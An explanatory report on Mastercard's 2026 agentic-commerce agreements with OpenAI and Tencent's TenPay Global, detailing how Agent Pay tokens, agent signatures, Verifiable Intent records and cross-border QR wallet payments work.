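# Mastercard's 2026 agreements with OpenAI and Tencent on shopping by AI agents and cross-border payments

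## What Mastercard announced with OpenAI and Tencent

Mastercard is a card network. It passes payment messages between banks and sets the rules for the cards that carry its name, but it doesn't issue cards or lend money. In the autumn of 2026 it disclosed two agreements on agentic commerce, where an AI agent does some or all of the shopping and may also pay. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as searching shops and placing an order.

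On 29 October 2026, Mastercard disclosed a partnership with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, alongside its third-quarter results. On 2 November, during Hong Kong FinTech Week, it signed a memorandum of understanding with TenPay Global, the cross-border payment platform of the Chinese technology group Tencent. The memorandum covers AI, QR-code payments by foreign visitors in Chinese shops, and remittances from people abroad to recipients in China.

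Mastercard describes its OpenAI partnership as already formed but has announced very few terms. More terms are public for its memorandum with Tencent, though most of them are plans.

### Shopping agents and the parties to a card payment

Suppose someone asks an AI agent for a waterproof jacket under $150, in a given size, to arrive by Friday. An agent with little autonomy finds three jackets and sends the links. One with more autonomy fills the basket at a shop and waits for the user to approve the order. A fully autonomous agent buys the jacket on a standing instruction, and the user learns of the purchase from the receipt. All of these count as agentic commerce, but a card network has a new problem to solve only when the agent itself presents a means of payment.

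Agents of that last kind have been paying over Mastercard's network for about a year. "Our first agentic transaction took place on our network this quarter," chief executive Michael Miebach told analysts on 30 October 2025 (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Cardholders of two American banks, U.S. Bank and Citibank, could then use Agent Pay, Mastercard's system for registering AI agents and letting them pay with substitute card numbers. Mastercard planned to extend it to the other American banks in November and to the rest of the world in early 2026. By July 2026, Mastercard (2026) was reporting live agent transactions "around the world" in its earnings review. Jorn Lambert, the company's head of product, has since called the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point", according to *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026). All of these descriptions come from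 Mastercard, which sells the service, and none includes the number of purchases.

To see where OpenAI and Tencent fit, it helps to follow an ordinary card purchase. Five parties take part: the shopper, the merchant, the merchant's bank or processor (the acquirer), the network, and the bank that gave the shopper the card (the issuer). A $100 order on a shop's website runs roughly like this:

1. The shopper enters a card number and the merchant sends it, with the amount, to its acquirer.
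2. The acquirer passes the request to the network, which uses the number to find the right issuer.
3. The issuer checks that the account is open, that the credit or balance is sufficient and that the payment does not look like fraud. It then approves or declines.
4. The answer travels back along the same path, usually within a second or two, and the merchant accepts the order. No money has moved yet.
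5. Later, often overnight, the acquirer submits the final amount. The network works out what each bank owes the others, and the issuer pays the acquirer $100 less a fee called interchange, which the issuer keeps.
6. The acquirer credits the merchant with what remains after its own charges and the network's. On a credit card, the shopper repays the issuer when the bill arrives.

If interchange on a $100 purchase came to $1.80 and the other charges to 70 cents, the merchant would receive $97.50. Real rates vary widely by country and type of card. Mastercard passes the payment messages between the banks and sets the rules for these transactions. *Mastercard revenue gains 14% to $9.8bn as services rise 19%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it routed 49.3 billion transactions this way between July and September 2026.

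OpenAI is not one of the five parties, but its software would stand in for the shopper at step 1. The acquirer, network and issuer would then handle a request made by a program. An ordinary payment message gives the issuer little to show whether the request came from an agent following the shopper's instructions or from a thief's script using the same card number. Mastercard's answer, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), is for agents to pay with tokenized versions of the cards people have already chosen, so that the rewards and controls on those accounts carry over. A payment token is a substitute card number that works only under set conditions, such as for one agent or at one merchant.

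PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Earnings* (2026) concludes from the card companies' latest quarterly results that merchants and payment processors, as well as the card network, have to prepare for tokenized purchases by AI agents. An agreement between Mastercard and an AI company therefore determines how an agent may present a card, but not how many shops are ready to accept it.

### The OpenAI partnership

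In his written statement in the results release, Miebach referred to "advancing Agentic Commerce" but did not name OpenAI, going by the text that Rijo reproduces. On the day of the results, Moadel (2026), in *Mastercard Rises 4% on Revenue and EPS Beat Led by Value-Added Services*, listed an OpenAI partnership and the Agent Pay tools among the sources of future growth that Miebach had cited. Four days later, the payments trade publication PYMNTS covered the deal in *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). The article calls it a "broad strategic partnership" that had been overlooked amid the earnings news, and reports Miebach as saying that it includes the use of Agent Pay and "goes well beyond" it.

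The only firm detail in Miebach's account is that OpenAI will use Agent Pay in some form. This probably means that an OpenAI agent could pay with a token tied to a user's Mastercard, but Miebach's words don't make clear whether this is possible yet or in which countries. "Well beyond" could cover almost any joint work. OpenAI might supply models for Mastercard's fraud systems or staff, or the two companies might write technical standards or sell jointly to banks. The phrase doesn't commit either company to any of these, put a value on the deal or indicate whether money passes between them.

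Miebach was speaking to investors on results day, when executives have an incentive to describe their business in grand terms. As Rijo points out, Mastercard does not report revenue from its payment tools for AI shopping assistants, so its accounts can't be used to check Miebach's description.

By October 2026, Mastercard and OpenAI had been in technical contact for at least a year. A year earlier, Miebach had said that Mastercard was working with OpenAI, Google and the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare on safety and security standards for agent payments, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard CEO Sees ‘Long Runway’ for Agentic Commerce*. Mastercard now ties OpenAI to a named product. This goes further than drafting standards in a group that included Google, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but it is a smaller step than "broad strategic partnership" might suggest to someone unaware of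 the earlier work.

### The Tencent memorandum

Much more is public about the agreement with Tencent. The fullest account is *腾讯TenPay Global与万事达卡签署合作备忘录，入境扫码支付、汇款与智能体支付同步推进* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (ITHome). It divides the work into three areas, and its wording is stronger for some than for others.

- **Visitors' payments.** The companies want travellers to be able to open the wallet or banking app that they already use at home and pay any merchant in mainland China that accepts payment by QR code. To that end they "plan to" combine their payment processing, currency conversion, risk management and fraud prevention, and to bring in wallet providers and other financial firms.
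- **Remittances.** TenPay Global will use Mastercard Move, Mastercard's money-transfer business, to deepen an existing service, so that more senders abroad can pay into Weixin Pay, the payment service in Tencent's Chinese messaging app (WeChat Pay to foreigners).
- **AI agents.** The companies will "explore" trust, security and interoperability in agent payments, around three Mastercard products. These are Agent Pay; Agent Connect, which gives a merchant a single connection to several AI agents and payment providers; and Virtual C-Suite, which offers small businesses AI advice on finance and operations.

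The language is firmest on remittances, where the service already exists. Tencent's *TenPay Global and Mastercard Collaborate to Enable Fast and Secure Remittances* (2025) announced in December 2025 that eligible senders could use Mastercard Move to send salaries and family support to a recipient's Weixin Pay balance or linked bank card. The visitors' payments also build on earlier work. When Mastercard (2026) launched Wallet Pay, a set of tools for connecting digital wallets across borders, on 10 September, it listed TenPay Global among the companies using it. Two weeks later Tencent released TenPayGo, an app for travellers to China that accepts foreign cards from seven card organisations, including Mastercard and Visa, as Xinhua's *Tech giant Tencent launches TenPayGo for overseas users travelling to China* (2026) reported. Visitors with a Mastercard could therefore already pay by QR code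 in China before the memorandum, provided they installed Tencent's app, a step the new agreement aims to remove.

Agent payments are the only area that does not build on an earlier service, and the companies have promised only to explore them. IT之家 does not mention a trial or give a date for the first agent purchase through Weixin Pay. It also does not report any sum of money, a launch date for the wider QR payments, which countries' wallets would come first, or whether the arrangement is exclusive.

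Companies usually sign a memorandum of understanding to record what they intend to do before they have negotiated a contract. Most memorandums state that the business terms are not binding, with exceptions for a few practical clauses covering confidentiality, the governing law, each side's costs, and sometimes a period during which neither side may negotiate with a rival. In a dispute, a court will generally look at the wording and at whether the parties intended to be bound, so a document titled "memorandum" can still be a contract. However, verbs such as "plan to" and "explore" are typical of non-binding memorandums. If this memorandum follows the usual pattern, either company could let the agent work lapse without owing the other anything, and a real service would need further contracts, probably a separate one for each of the three areas.

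### Visa, PayPal and UnionPay have agreements with the same partners

PayPal and Visa both announced partnerships with OpenAI before Mastercard did. PayPal announced its partnership, which allows purchases through ChatGPT, in October 2025, and its shares jumped on the news, as the financial news site Yellow reported at the time. Visa, Mastercard's larger rival, followed on 10 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026), Visa aimed to make it easier for developers and merchants to accept Visa payments that AI agents initiate. The next day, Hale's *OpenAI agents will soon be able to make Visa payments for you* (2026) still described the service as forthcoming. Mastercard disclosed its agreement more than four months after that.

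Visa and Tencent signed an agreement on about 31 October, within days of Mastercard's and closely resembling it. AiSeek's *Visa and Tencent Partner on Agentic Commerce and Cross-Border Payments* (2026), an automated digest of news coverage, lists easier payments for people travelling into and out of China, cross-border money movement, and an intention to investigate payments by AI agents, again with no launch date. It also lists payment tools for the agents that software developers use, which Mastercard's agreement does not include. According to the digest, Visa describes its agentic business as at an early stage and very small compared with the rest of the company.

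UnionPay International, the overseas arm of China's own card network, signed a memorandum on remittances with Tencent's TenPay Global on 6 November, also during Hong Kong FinTech Week. According to its release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *UnionPay International and Tencent’s TenPay Global Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the two companies agreed to "jointly explore" transfer services and lower the cost of the last leg of a transfer. UnionPay was the third card network to sign an agreement with Tencent within about a week, and all three agreements dealt with moving money across China's border.

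Mastercard's own descriptions leave open whether the agreements are exclusive, but these dates suggest they are not. If Visa had obtained exclusive rights from OpenAI in June, Mastercard could hardly have announced a partnership covering Agent Pay in October. UnionPay signed on remittances four days after Mastercard did, so Mastercard's memorandum presumably gave it no exclusive claim to that business. Some narrower exclusivity is possible, say for a single feature or for a few months in one country, but nothing in the reports points to it.

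There is a commercial reason to expect open arrangements, since an assistant that could pay only with a Mastercard couldn't complete purchases for people who have only Visa cards. Tencent has a similar interest in accepting as many foreign wallets and cards as it can. By August 2026 it had agreements with nearly 50 foreign wallet operators, including PayPal, according to Xinhua's *China's Tencent expands QR payment services with major Southeast Asian e-wallet platform* (2026).

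Mastercard has also kept signing agreements with other companies. In May, Mastercard (2026) announced a partnership with JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, that likewise combines payments by foreign visitors with work on AI in commerce. Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese telephone company, followed on 19 November. It is connecting its platform for travellers' eSIMs (SIM cards in software form) to Agent Pay, according to PYMNTS's *Rakuten Teams With Mastercard to Power Agentic Commerce* (2026). The OpenAI and Tencent agreements keep Mastercard level with Visa at two very important companies, but they do not shut Visa out of either.

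### Whether the two agreements connect

Nobody has announced a system in which ChatGPT shops in China and pays through Weixin, although Mastercard's two announcements came within five days of each other and PYMNTS put both in one headline. One obstacle is that OpenAI has long left mainland China off the list of places where it offers ChatGPT. In July 2024 it also began to block access to its programming interface from places not on its list. Unless that policy has changed, a resident of Shanghai cannot officially use ChatGPT to buy anything, with or without a Mastercard. Tencent also builds its own AI models and assistants, and would have little reason to give an American competitor access to Weixin's shoppers.

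Purchases from outside China could still link the two agreements. An American planning a trip might ask ChatGPT to reserve a table or buy a museum ticket from a Chinese business that takes only Weixin Pay. Weixin Pay's systems would then have to accept a payment made with a token that Mastercard had created for an OpenAI agent, and the merchant, the issuer and Tencent would all need to agree on who had authorised it. Mastercard and TenPay Global say they will explore three subjects, and one of them, "interoperability", is broad enough to include such a case. But IT之家's account of the memorandum does not mention OpenAI, and the only thing the two agreements visibly share is a Mastercard product, Agent Pay.

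## How Mastercard Agent Pay handles a purchase by an AI agent

Agent Pay mostly uses parts that card networks already had. When it launched the service in April 2025, Mastercard (2025) described the tokens as an extension of those behind contactless phone payments, subscriptions and cards kept on file. Mastercard added a register of approved agents, a token that belongs to one agent, and a way for banks and merchants to recognise an agent's payment.

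Agent Pay became available to all Mastercard cardholders in the United States in November 2025, according to *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, a guide by the vendor Eco. Cardholders still need to find an AI agent that supports it. In Asia and the Pacific, Mastercard introduced Agent Pay one market at a time, with live purchases in Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Malaysia, India, South Korea and Taiwan. On 27 March 2026 it announced its first live purchase in Hong Kong, a ride to the airport.

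### Registering the agent and the card

An AI agent from the payments company CardInfoLink booked a ride in Hong Kong through hoppa, which arranges taxis and airport limousines. Mastercard carried out the transaction with HSBC and DBS Hong Kong, and reported similar ones on cards from other banks in the city (Mastercard, 2026). It did not publish the fare or a detailed account of the booking, so this section takes most of the steps from Mastercard's general documentation.

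Before an agent can pay, its developer has to register it with Mastercard. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, lists what an agent must do to be certified. It must confirm who the consumer is and get explicit permission to buy. It must also pay with tokens, never store card numbers, follow privacy rules, and pass on exactly what the consumer asked for, including quantities and constraints. The last requirement is probably the hardest to certify, because a language model that handles a thousand test requests correctly may still misread the next one.

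An agent that passes goes into a registry, and its developer places a public key in Mastercard's directory. The developer keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to sign the agent's messages. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since.

The passenger then links a card, and the agent's platform requests a token from Mastercard to stand for it. Mastercard issues a separate token to each agent, so if someone links one card to two agents, the issuing bank can cancel either token without replacing the card. A token can also be limited to a single use, a period of time or a maximum amount. It has the same format as a card number, so the agent can enter it in an ordinary payment form. The merchant's payment processor sends the token to Mastercard, which exchanges it for the real card number before the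 payment request reaches the bank.

An attacker who takes control of an agent can spend with its token, up to whatever limits apply, without the card number. Tight limits on the token therefore matter more than keeping the card number secret. Mastercard tells merchants that even a compromised agent "yields no usable payment data", but this is true only of the card number, which the agent never has.

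Mastercard does not allow agents to pay with a card that the shopper has stored with a merchant, even when they log in to the shopper's account there. A payment with a stored card would be processed as an ordinary purchase, and the issuer would have no sign that an agent had made it. Mastercard makes agents responsible for following this rule and does not ask merchants to take any action.

The user approved the Hong Kong ride with a Mastercard passkey, a sign-in key stored on the user's device and unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Once the key is unlocked, the device uses it to sign the approval. Because the key never leaves the device, an agent running on a company's servers can't approve its own purchase. If the user won't be there to see the final order, they have to sign a set of limits instead, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted merchants.

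### How merchants tell a registered agent from an unwanted bot

Online shops have spent years trying to block bots that copy prices, buy up scarce goods for resale or test stolen card numbers. The usual defences don't separate these bots from a helpful shopping agent. Any bot can copy the text that identifies a browser, agents' internet addresses change as they move between cloud servers, and CAPTCHA puzzles block both kinds of program.

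Agent Pay relies on Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard under which an agent signs each request it sends to a website. The check usually takes place at a company such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic before it reaches the merchant's own servers. As Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe Cloudflare's procedure, its software does the following:

1. It looks for a signature and for the identifier of the key that made it.
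2. It fetches the matching public key, which for agents registered with Mastercard is in Mastercard's directory.
3. It confirms that the signature has not expired.
4. It checks that the request contains a one-time value that it has not seen recently, so that nobody can copy a genuine request and send it again.
5. It reads a tag that identifies the kind of visit.
6. It verifies the signature itself.

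A request that passes the check gets into the shop, and one that fails is handled under the merchant's policy for other bots. Many merchants only have to change a setting at their traffic-filtering company. In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (2025), Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, presented this as the attraction of the scheme, because a shop could accept agents without writing new code.

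Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes further checks that merchants can add at the payment stage. The agent can send a hash of the payment details with the order, which is a short code computed from the details that changes if they change. The merchant computes its own hash from the details it received in the form. If the two hashes differ, the merchant should decline the payment, because a malicious script on the page may have replaced the details. The agent can also send a signed identity token that lets the merchant recognise a returning customer and apply loyalty points or member prices.

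Many real customers will use unregistered agents. Mastercard names OpenClaw, Agent Zero and Hermes Agent, open-source programs that people run themselves, and advises merchants not to block them just because they are unregistered. It recommends the same precautions as for any online card payment, such as the security code, an address check, and 3-D Secure, in which the bank asks the cardholder to confirm the payment. A merchant that follows this advice gives signed agents full access, monitors agents it recognises by other means, and treats the rest as ordinary bots.

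Signatures identify the company behind an agent. Hoppa could use a signature to confirm that a registered agent was making the booking, but not to check whether the agent had understood the passenger's request.

### What the issuer sees

When the payment request reaches the issuer, the token marks it as coming from an agent, so the issuer can apply rules that it would not apply to a cardholder typing in a number. For instance, it might accept small payments from agents automatically and ask for confirmation in its app above a certain amount. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for AP2, Google's open protocol for payments by agents, allows the issuer, the merchant or the supplier of the card credential to challenge the user in this way before the payment goes ahead.

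Mastercard tells merchants that fraud detection, chargeback rights and dispute procedures apply to agent payments as they do to others. A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. In such a dispute, the issuer would want to know what the passenger had asked for. An ordinary payment message contains an amount, a merchant and a card, but has no room for details of the request, such as when the car should arrive.

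### What Verifiable Intent records

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to supply the missing evidence. It is a signed record, which other parties can check, of what the user authorised an agent to buy. Fourez (2026) announced it on 5 March 2026 in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* and said that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay "in the coming months". The published specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), is a draft (version 0.1). The record has up to three layers, depending on whether the user approves the final order or sets limits in advance.

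| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider, which supplies the card credential | The user's email address, the card's last four digits, the card network, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2, approved on the spot | The user's device | The final order and the final payment details | About 15 minutes |
| 2, limits set in advance | The user's device | Limits on the order and on the payment, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
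| 3, only where the user set limits | The agent | The final payment details for the network, and the final order for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

The layers form a chain because each contains the key needed to check the next. A bank or merchant first checks the credential provider's signature on layer 1, which authenticates the user's device, and then uses the device's key to check layer 2. If the user has delegated the decision, layer 2 contains the agent's key. Only the holder of that key can produce a valid layer 3, so another agent that obtained the user's instructions couldn't use them.

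When the user approves a purchase on the spot, the agent only forwards an order the user has seen, so there is no third layer. Mastercard gives the example of someone buying three particular tennis balls for $5.99. When the user sets limits in advance, they might ask for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop, and the agent would choose the goods and assemble the order while they were away.

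Each party receives only part of the record. In a technique called selective disclosure, the signer signs a hash of each field instead of the field itself. The holder can then reveal one field and withhold the others, and the recipient can check the revealed field against its signed hash. The network receives the payment part of layer 3, and the merchant receives the order part. A shared reference computed from the order links the two parts, so an agent cannot show hoppa one booking and have the network pay for another.

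Separating the parts also matters for prices. Fourez said in 2025 that the data sent to merchants included transaction limits, and a merchant that knows a customer will pay HK$500 has a reason not to quote HK$400. Verifiable Intent puts the spending limit in the payment part, so Hoppa would not need to see it to accept the booking.

In *Verifiable Intent — environment.\* Constraint Family*, two outside developers, Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), list the limits a user can set on an agent's purchase and propose an addition to them. The user can restrict the order to certain merchants and items, and can also restrict who receives the money, the amount, the total budget and how often a payment recurs. Software that meets a type of limit it doesn't recognise must reject the whole instruction, which is safer than letting the agent spend without that limit. Borthwick and Msebenzi object that all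 these limits concern the transaction and none concerns conditions outside it at that moment, such as whether a market is open or a digital wallet still has money in it.

For ordinary shopping, a more serious gap is that the specification doesn't require software to stop an order when the goods don't match the description the user signed, such as a blue jacket instead of a green one. Mastercard distinguishes limits that software enforces at the time of purchase (amount, payee and merchant) from descriptive fields such as product name, brand, colour and size, which "provide informational context". The user's signature covers the descriptive fields too, so they can serve as evidence afterwards.

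The agent will often be the one that turns the user's words into limits. If it misinterprets the request and the user signs the limits without reading them, the record will be authentic but won't reflect what the user asked for. AP2 tries to reduce this risk by requiring the agent to state its interpretation of the request before the user approves. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet a loosely worded request can also require the user to return and confirm.

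Verifiable Intent does not cover dispute resolution, so it provides evidence but does not settle who pays when an agent gets an order wrong. The details may also change, because the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced in April that it would draw on both Verifiable Intent and AP2 to write common standards for purchases by agents.

### Testing the limits on the airport ride

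Suppose the Hong Kong passenger had wanted the agent to book without further approval. The passenger asks for a car at 6 a.m. the next day with room for four suitcases, and the agent estimates the fare at HK$400. The passenger signs a permission that limits the fare to HK$500, names hoppa as the only permitted merchant and payee, and expires after 24 hours. These figures and conditions are assumptions. The table shows how the specification's rules would apply to several possible changes to the order after that.

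| Change to the order | What the software can check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fare rises to HK$520 | Maximum amount | Stopped |
| The fare rises to HK$480 | Maximum amount | Goes through |
| The agent books with another car company | Permitted merchant | Stopped |
| The payment goes to someone other than hoppa | Permitted payee | Stopped |
| The agent books two days later | Expiry of the permission | Stopped |
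| The agent books the same HK$400 ride twice | Total budget, if the passenger set one | Stopped only with a budget |
| The car comes at 6 p.m. | Nothing | Missed |
| The car is too small for the suitcases | The list of permitted items, if it identifies the type of car | Usually missed |
| The fare is non-refundable | Nothing | Missed |

The checks are good at limiting how much money the passenger can lose and who can receive it, but they do much less to ensure that the ride is useful. If the agent books a HK$400 car from hoppa for a time twelve hours too late, the purchase satisfies every limit but the passenger misses the flight. For many purchases, a wrong detail like this is probably a more common danger than overspending.

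The small car is the doubtful case. The limits covered by the user's signature include the permitted items. Software could check the class of car if hoppa gave each class its own product code and the passenger's limits included the right code. It couldn't reliably check a description in words, such as "large car".

If the passenger instead approved the purchase on the spot, they would see and sign a finished booking for HK$400 at a stated time. A later rise to HK$480 would fail, even though it is below HK$500, because the passenger signed for HK$400. A change of pick-up time would also fail if hoppa had included the time in the order. The remaining risk is that the passenger approves a booking that already contains a mistake, which depends on how carefully they read the phone screen before touching the fingerprint sensor.

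The real booking seems to have been closer to this second kind. Mastercard described the passkey as securing "purchase confirmation", which suggests that someone approved the ride itself. Its announcement mentions no spending limit and no Verifiable Intent record. The specification was then three weeks old, and Mastercard had not yet connected it to Agent Pay. The Hong Kong ride is evidence that the token and the passkey work with local banks, but it did not test an agent spending alone within limits.

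### Agent Connect

An agent that shops through a website has to read pages designed for people, and it can misread a price or press the wrong button. A direct connection to the merchant's systems avoids this, but each pair of merchant and agent needs its own. If 2,000 merchants wanted to sell through the same five agents, they would need 10,000 connections. With a shared hub, each merchant and each agent connects once, for a total of 2,005 connections.

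Mastercard introduced Agent Connect, a hub for purchases by AI agents, in September 2026. Mastercard describes three stages of a purchase. The agent first searches product data that the merchant has authorised, and can request current prices and stock. It then fills a basket and gets the final cost with tax and delivery. Finally, it pays through Agent Pay, with a Mastercard or another network's card. The merchant remains the merchant of record, which means it legally makes the sale and is responsible for refunds.

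For the airport ride, hoppa would supply its cars and fares as data, so the agent would no longer have to find them on a web page. That could prevent some of the errors in the table. An agent is less likely to confuse "6 a.m." and "6 p.m." when they are separate values in a data field than when it uses a drop-down menu, although it could still choose the wrong one.

Agent Connect is much newer than Agent Pay, and Mastercard describes much of it as still to come. The service starts in the United States, the technology companies involved plan to use it, and support for several protocols will come later. It is part of a larger package for merchants that also includes tools for building a shopping assistant on their own sites. The package will also let merchants use a design for commerce agents from the AI company Anthropic, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard launches Agent Connect for agentic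 commerce*.

Merchants with direct connections do more of the checking. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* lists tests for these merchants, which include rejecting a purchase outside the user's limits and verifying each layer of the Verifiable Intent record. Merchants that accept agents only through their ordinary web forms don't have to do either.

### How this could fit into ChatGPT

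OpenAI already has its own way to pass an order from ChatGPT to a shop, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which it published with the payments company Stripe in September 2025. The protocol is an open specification that any merchant or AI assistant can adopt. A merchant supplies a product feed, which Mastercard says can be updated as often as every 15 minutes, and publishes a file describing what its checkout can do. In the original version of the protocol, a purchase then runs as follows.

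When the user decides to buy, ChatGPT sends the merchant a message to open a checkout, listing the items and usually a delivery address. The merchant replies with prices, tax, delivery options and a total. If the user chooses faster delivery, ChatGPT sends an update and the merchant recalculates. The merchant's figures apply throughout, so ChatGPT can't guarantee a price the merchant hasn't confirmed. A final message completes the order, and either side can cancel before then.

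OpenAI sends the user's card details separately to the merchant's payment provider, with an allowance that specifies the maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout and expiry time. The provider stores the details and returns a delegated payment token. ChatGPT includes this token in its final message to the merchant, which uses it to charge the card through the provider. If the allowance for a HK$400 ride is also HK$400, the provider should refuse a charge of HK$480.

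The merchant remains the seller, and OpenAI is not the merchant of record. The merchant decides whether to accept the order, takes the payment, delivers the goods and handles returns. Merchants have the same role under Agent Connect.

When OpenAI sends the card details in this process, it could use a Mastercard token, because the original protocol allows a card network's token in place of the actual card number. The purchase would then involve two tokens. Mastercard's token would stand for the card and let the issuer see that ChatGPT was paying. The payment provider's token would let one merchant charge up to a set amount for one order.

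This arrangement is an inference from Mastercard's more general statements. In 2025, Fourez listed the Agentic Commerce Protocol among the protocols that merchants could use with Agent Pay's data, and Mastercard says Verifiable Intent can work with the protocol. Miebach has said that the OpenAI partnership includes Agent Pay. None of this establishes that ChatGPT will send a Mastercard token through the protocol or attach a Verifiable Intent record to an order.

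ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the software operates websites itself, could also pay by entering a Mastercard token in a shop's payment form, much as any other registered agent would. It already signs its requests with Web Bot Auth. An agent registered for Agent Pay would use Mastercard's directory and tag, but the sample ChatGPT signature in Mastercard's guide points to OpenAI's own key and has a generic tag. This suggests that ChatGPT was not identifying itself to shops as an Agent Pay agent when Mastercard wrote the guide, some months before Mastercard disclosed the partnership.

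OpenAI is also helping to write the common rules. It co-chairs the FIDO Alliance's group on agent authentication with Google and the pharmacy company CVS Health, while Mastercard and Visa co-chair the group on payments, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*. OpenAI's role makes it more likely that ChatGPT will eventually produce records that card networks can read. Mastercard has not announced which route the partnership will use, or whether users will be able to set limits in advance and let ChatGPT buy while they are away.

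## What the Tencent agreement would change for payments into China

A shop in mainland China can take payments with just a printed QR code. The customer scans it with a phone, and the money moves from a balance or a linked bank card to the merchant's account. Most of these payments go through two apps, Weixin Pay and its rival Alipay, and many small shops have no terminal for foreign cards. An industry expert quoted in the Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报) article *银行卡清算市场将再添新主体 央行批准Visa在境内筹备银行卡清算机构* (2026) says China has moved from the age of the bank card to the age of mobile payment. Visitors who arrive with only a foreign card or a wallet app from home may be unable to pay for a taxi.

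Mastercard's memorandum with TenPay Global is meant to let more visitors to China pay with the wallet app they already have. It would most help those whose wallet doesn't yet work there and who have no international card. Visitors with a Mastercard have had another way to pay for several years.

### Linked cards and home wallets

In November 2019, Mastercard announced that it was working with Tencent, which runs Weixin Pay, and Ant Financial, which owned Alipay, so that foreign cardholders could pay through the two Chinese apps. *Mastercard works with Tencent and Ant Financial to enable new payments choices* (Patel, 2019) included train tickets, taxi rides and groceries among the purchases that visitors had trouble making without cash. When a visitor pays with a linked card, Weixin Pay charges the foreign card and the shop receives an ordinary Weixin payment.

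Before the 2023 Asian Games, FF News explained that a traveller could register for Weixin Pay with a passport and then link a Mastercard credit or debit card. This works, but the traveller has to install a Chinese app, verify their identity and own a card that the app accepts.

Paying from a home wallet avoids all of this, and some visitors can already do it. TenPay Global (2025) reported in November that it had connected wallets from Hong Kong, Mongolia, Singapore and Vietnam to a new Chinese payment gateway, and that more than 20 other partners would follow. In May 2026, Tencent announced a link with PayPal for American visitors, according to Xinhua's *Tech giant Tencent launches payment app for inbound visitors* (2026). ShopeePay, a Southeast Asian wallet, joined in August. Xinhua reported that it started with users in Singapore and Thailand and planned to add Malaysia, Vietnam and the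 Philippines.

Mastercard would mainly add more wallets to an existing service. Most of the partners TenPay Global listed in 2025 were Asian, with a few exceptions such as PayPal and Venmo in the United States. The companies using Mastercard's Wallet Pay tools include Mercado Pago in Latin America, MTN in Africa and DaviPlata in Colombia. A DaviPlata customer with money in the app but no card that works abroad could then pay in a Chinese shop. An American with a Mastercard would not have to set up another app.

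Several other Wallet Pay users, including GCash in the Philippines and KakaoPay in South Korea, connect through Alipay+. Ant International, a Singapore-based company that grew out of Alipay's owner, runs this gateway for foreign wallets. These wallets' customers can generally pay Alipay merchants in China already, so they would gain less from a second route through Weixin Pay.

Alipay+ connects more than 50 wallets and banking apps, according to Mastercard, and this helps explain Tencent's interest. *腾讯与Visa深化跨境支付合作 探索智能体支付* (2026), a report by the Chinese business publisher Caixin (财新网), calls Tencent a latecomer to cross-border payments. It suggests that Visa's network could make Tencent a strong competitor to Alipay and UnionPay International abroad. Mastercard's network could help Tencent in the same way.

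The promise to visitors slightly predates the memorandum. When Mastercard launched Wallet Pay in September, Wenhui Yang, chief executive of TenPay Global's Singapore company, said visitors "will be able to" use their home wallets at tens of millions of Weixin Pay merchants. In November the companies still described this as a plan.

### One QR payment from scan to settlement

Suppose an American visitor buys a ¥70 lunch in Chengdu with a home wallet that has joined Wallet Pay. At an assumed rate of 7 yuan to the dollar, the lunch costs $10. Mastercard and TenPay Global have not published the exact route, but from what they have announced and from how wallet payments usually work, it would probably look like this:

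1. The visitor scans the Weixin Pay code on the counter with the home wallet and types in ¥70. In some shops the cashier would instead scan a code on the visitor's phone.
2. The wallet sends the request to Wallet Pay, which forwards it to TenPay Global.
3. TenPay Global passes it into China, where Weixin Pay identifies the merchant and returns the shop's name.
4. The wallet shows the name and the price in dollars. If the companies in the chain kept 2% for converting the currency, the visitor would see $10.20. The visitor approves with a fingerprint or a PIN.
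5. The wallet checks that the balance is sufficient and that the payment doesn't look like theft. On the Chinese side, Weixin Pay checks the merchant.
6. The wallet deducts the money and the shop gets a confirmation, usually within seconds.
7. The companies settle afterwards. The wallet's provider pays what it owes in its own currency, and the merchant receives yuan from Weixin Pay, less its usual fee.

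The merchant needs no card terminal and no contract with Mastercard. For the shop this is one more Weixin payment.

Mastercard and TenPay Global plan to combine their fraud prevention, probably because in step 5 the home wallet knows its customer but has never dealt with the restaurant, while Weixin Pay knows only the restaurant. If a noodle shop that normally takes ¥30 payments suddenly received ¥3,000 from each of 20 foreign phones, no single wallet might notice anything odd, but Weixin Pay could see the pattern. The companies have not announced who would bear the loss if a fraudulent payment got past both sets of checks.

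One weakness is that the wallet provider, Mastercard, TenPay Global and Weixin Pay may all want some income from a payment as small as a $10 lunch. No fees are public. A provider with millions of customers who travel to China, such as PayPal, has good reason to connect to TenPay Global directly. Mastercard's route makes more sense for providers with too few such customers to justify building their own connection.

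### The central bank's payment gateway

At step 3 the payment would probably cross the border through the Cross-Border Interconnection Payment Gateway, a QR payment system approved by the People's Bank of China, the central bank. According to TenPay Global, a foreign institution connects to the gateway once and can then work with the payment companies on the Chinese side. The gateway provides a common technical interface, carries transaction information across the border, and monitors and analyses the transactions.

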